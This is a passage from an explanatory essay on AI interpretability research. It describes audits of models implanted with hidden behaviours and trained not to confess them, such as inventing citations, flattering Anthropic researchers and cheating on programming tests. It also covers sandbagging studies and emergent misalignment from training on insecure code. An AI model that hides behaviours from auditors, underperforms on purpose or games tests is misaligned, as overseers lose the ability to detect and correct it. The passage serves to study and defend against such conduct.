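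*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that complete reverse-engineering is still a reasonable bet for some people, but that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical tasks. One commenter argued that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

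### Looking for behaviour that somebody has hidden

Some behaviour is rare enough for ordinary tests to miss. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one that triggers the misbehaviour. Researchers can test how well auditors find such behaviour by hiding it in a model and giving the auditors different tools.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that reveal nothing or by using a method that also penalises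 confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one extra tool. It finished with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, and it made 16 attempts at each model with each tool. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
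| Writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write varied prompts. They gave the auditor no advantage over chat when it had to come up with the prompts itself.

The five tools that use a model's internals helped most with models trained on documents and by imitation, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference with models trained by imitation on example conversations, and made the auditor slightly worse at finding behaviours in models trained with the penalty.

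But the success of the behavioural tools also depended on how the models had been trained. Having the model continue raw text succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on models trained on documents and by imitation, unsurprisingly, since these models had learned about their behaviour from raw text. On models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and been penalised for confessing it, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that has developed a bad behaviour by accident.

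Individual cases show where each kind of access helps. In one, a model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts on the easiest version of the model. Sparse autoencoder features related to governance and criticism of government prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two of the behavioural tools.

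Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the auditor find this. But when the auditor made the model write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of such users. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. A suitable prompt could therefore bring out information in the model that direct questions did not.

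The internal tools did poorly partly because the auditor made poor use of them. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering did harm in a different way, by making models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads. A more capable auditor might use the same internal evidence better. But narrow training of this kind leaves traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read, so internal tools may do worse on behaviour that comes from broader training.

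Results from other audits are more mixed. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams of human auditors discovered it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Minder and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a comparison of a model's activations before and after training, and it identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with access to internals on models that withheld information, but they used fixed tests, in which an auditor doesn't choose what to try next.

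Behavioural access failed most seriously in tests of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. A model that can score 90 per cent but aims for 60 produces much the same results as one that can only score 60. A prompt may happen to bring out the hidden ability, but if none does, an auditor has no reason to suspect from the scores that the model can do better.

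### Emergent misalignment from the outside

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and found that the models also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on matched control data did not. This phenomenon, called emergent misalignment, is a good test of the two approaches because researchers have studied both the models' behaviour and their internal representations.

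Behavioural studies usually measure misalignment as a single rate. A second language model scores answers to a few harmless questions, and the rate is the share of answers that score below a threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that such rates capture the size of the effect fairly well but depend on the judge model, the threshold and the questions. Models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. A model that has only become less capable may also look misaligned.

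Measuring several behaviours over time gives more information. *Emergent Misalignment*, a conference paper on how the effect develops, tested checkpoints saved while a small Qwen model was trained on flawed medical or mathematical data. With medical data, the model started making things up 18 to 22 checkpoints before it started giving malicious answers. With mathematical data, it made things up more and more but never became malicious. An increase in made-up answers could therefore warn of malicious ones in the medical case, but would be a false alarm in the mathematical case.

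Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values in character as various people. They computed moral susceptibility, which measures how much the answers vary between characters, and moral robustness, which measures how consistent the answers are when the model plays the same character again. For example, susceptibility is high if a model answers very differently as a nurse than as a pirate, and robustness is low if its answers as the nurse change from one attempt to the next.

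Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by an average of 55 per cent across four models and lowered robustness by 65 per cent. Training on secure code left susceptibility near its original level and reduced robustness less. Costa and Vicente interpret this as a sign that the models had become internally less able to keep characters distinct and consistent. The results fit that interpretation, but they are also roughly what one would expect if the models had become more erratic in general, since random answers are inconsistent for every character. The secure-code comparison makes general damage from training on code less likely, but it cannot show whether the models contain anything like a store of characters.

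### Emergent misalignment from the inside

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which OpenAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that correspond to misaligned "personas". One of these, a toxic persona, predicted emergent misalignment best. Changing the activation of the persona features changed how misaligned the models were, across several models and kinds of training data, and the researchers could reduce the misalignment this way.

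A behavioural law cannot provide that kind of control. Someone who knows that insecure code causes the problem can remove the code from the training data, but the persona features offer a way to correct a model that has already been trained. They may also explain why narrow training has such broad effects. If one internal variable influences the model's tone and intentions in every conversation, training that shifts it in one setting will shift it in all of them.

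Rao and colleagues tested how stable this misalignment is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and reversed the order in a second experiment. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Risky advice quickly made it misaligned. Training on only 40 examples of safe advice then removed the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. It seemed that brief training on good examples might give lasting protection.

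The explanation was the length of the answers. The safe advice in the training data was much longer than the risky advice. When Rao and colleagues made the two similar in length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model became misaligned again when they went back to training it on risky advice. Answer length is a training condition that anyone can measure without looking inside the network, and any correct explanation of the original result has to include it.

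They also checked an internal sign that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment. Let v_t be the weights that training has added to the model after t steps. The measure is

cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

which is the cosine of the angle between the direction back to where the weights were five steps earlier and the direction on to where they will be five steps later. It is −1 if training moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns through a right angle and 1 if it doubles back. Turner and colleagues (2025) had found a sharp change of direction at about the point where misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues found a spike at step 200 of the first round of training, but it did not match the rise in misalignment, and it did not recur in later rounds. Instead the measure went up and down throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse.

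This is good evidence against using that measure as a warning sign. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's persona features, which Rao and colleagues did not test and which are patterns of activation rather than changes of direction in the weights. They also used only one model and mostly one dataset. Repeating their experiment while recording the toxic persona feature would be more informative. If the feature rose and fell with misalignment in every round, even with answers matched for length, it would be a much better internal warning sign than the measure that failed.

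### Are behaviour and mechanism rivals?

Williams and colleagues call the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading". A mechanism explains how a system does something, so the search for one begins with a careful description of what the system does. Strange behaviour in unusual cases, such as the failures on rare ciphers, narrows down the possible mechanisms. And when researchers change an activation to find out what it does, they judge its effect by the output.

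Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may give one broad feature or split it into several narrow ones, and researchers often treat this as a sign that the method has not yet found the real features. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without deciding which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers don't need to decide either. A description that is good for controlling a model's output need not be the best one for detecting deception.

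Defenders of behavioural work can accept all this and still argue for starting with behaviour. Their best argument is that every claim about internals must eventually be borne out by behaviour anyway, and behavioural experiments are easy to run and give results that do not depend on how one divides up the network. The audits partly support them, since the most successful tools needed no access to activations.

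The best argument against studying only behaviour is that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Small transformers trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, can learn different algorithms for doing it. The possible questions are finite, so a researcher could test two such networks on all of them and find no errors, even though the networks work differently. This difference hardly matters for clock arithmetic, but it matters a great deal for a model that passes every safety test, because the researcher needs to know how it will behave in situations the tests did not cover.

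Research on introspection shows how the two approaches can work together. Early studies asked language models about themselves and checked their answers. But a model can answer accurately by applying what it has read about language models. After philosophers pointed this out, Binder and colleagues (2025) compared each model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on the first one's outputs. If the first model predicts itself better, it must be using something the second did not learn from those outputs. Lindsey (2025) went further by planting states inside models and asking whether they noticed anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that the results show only that models can detect that something has changed, not that they have direct access to what changed.
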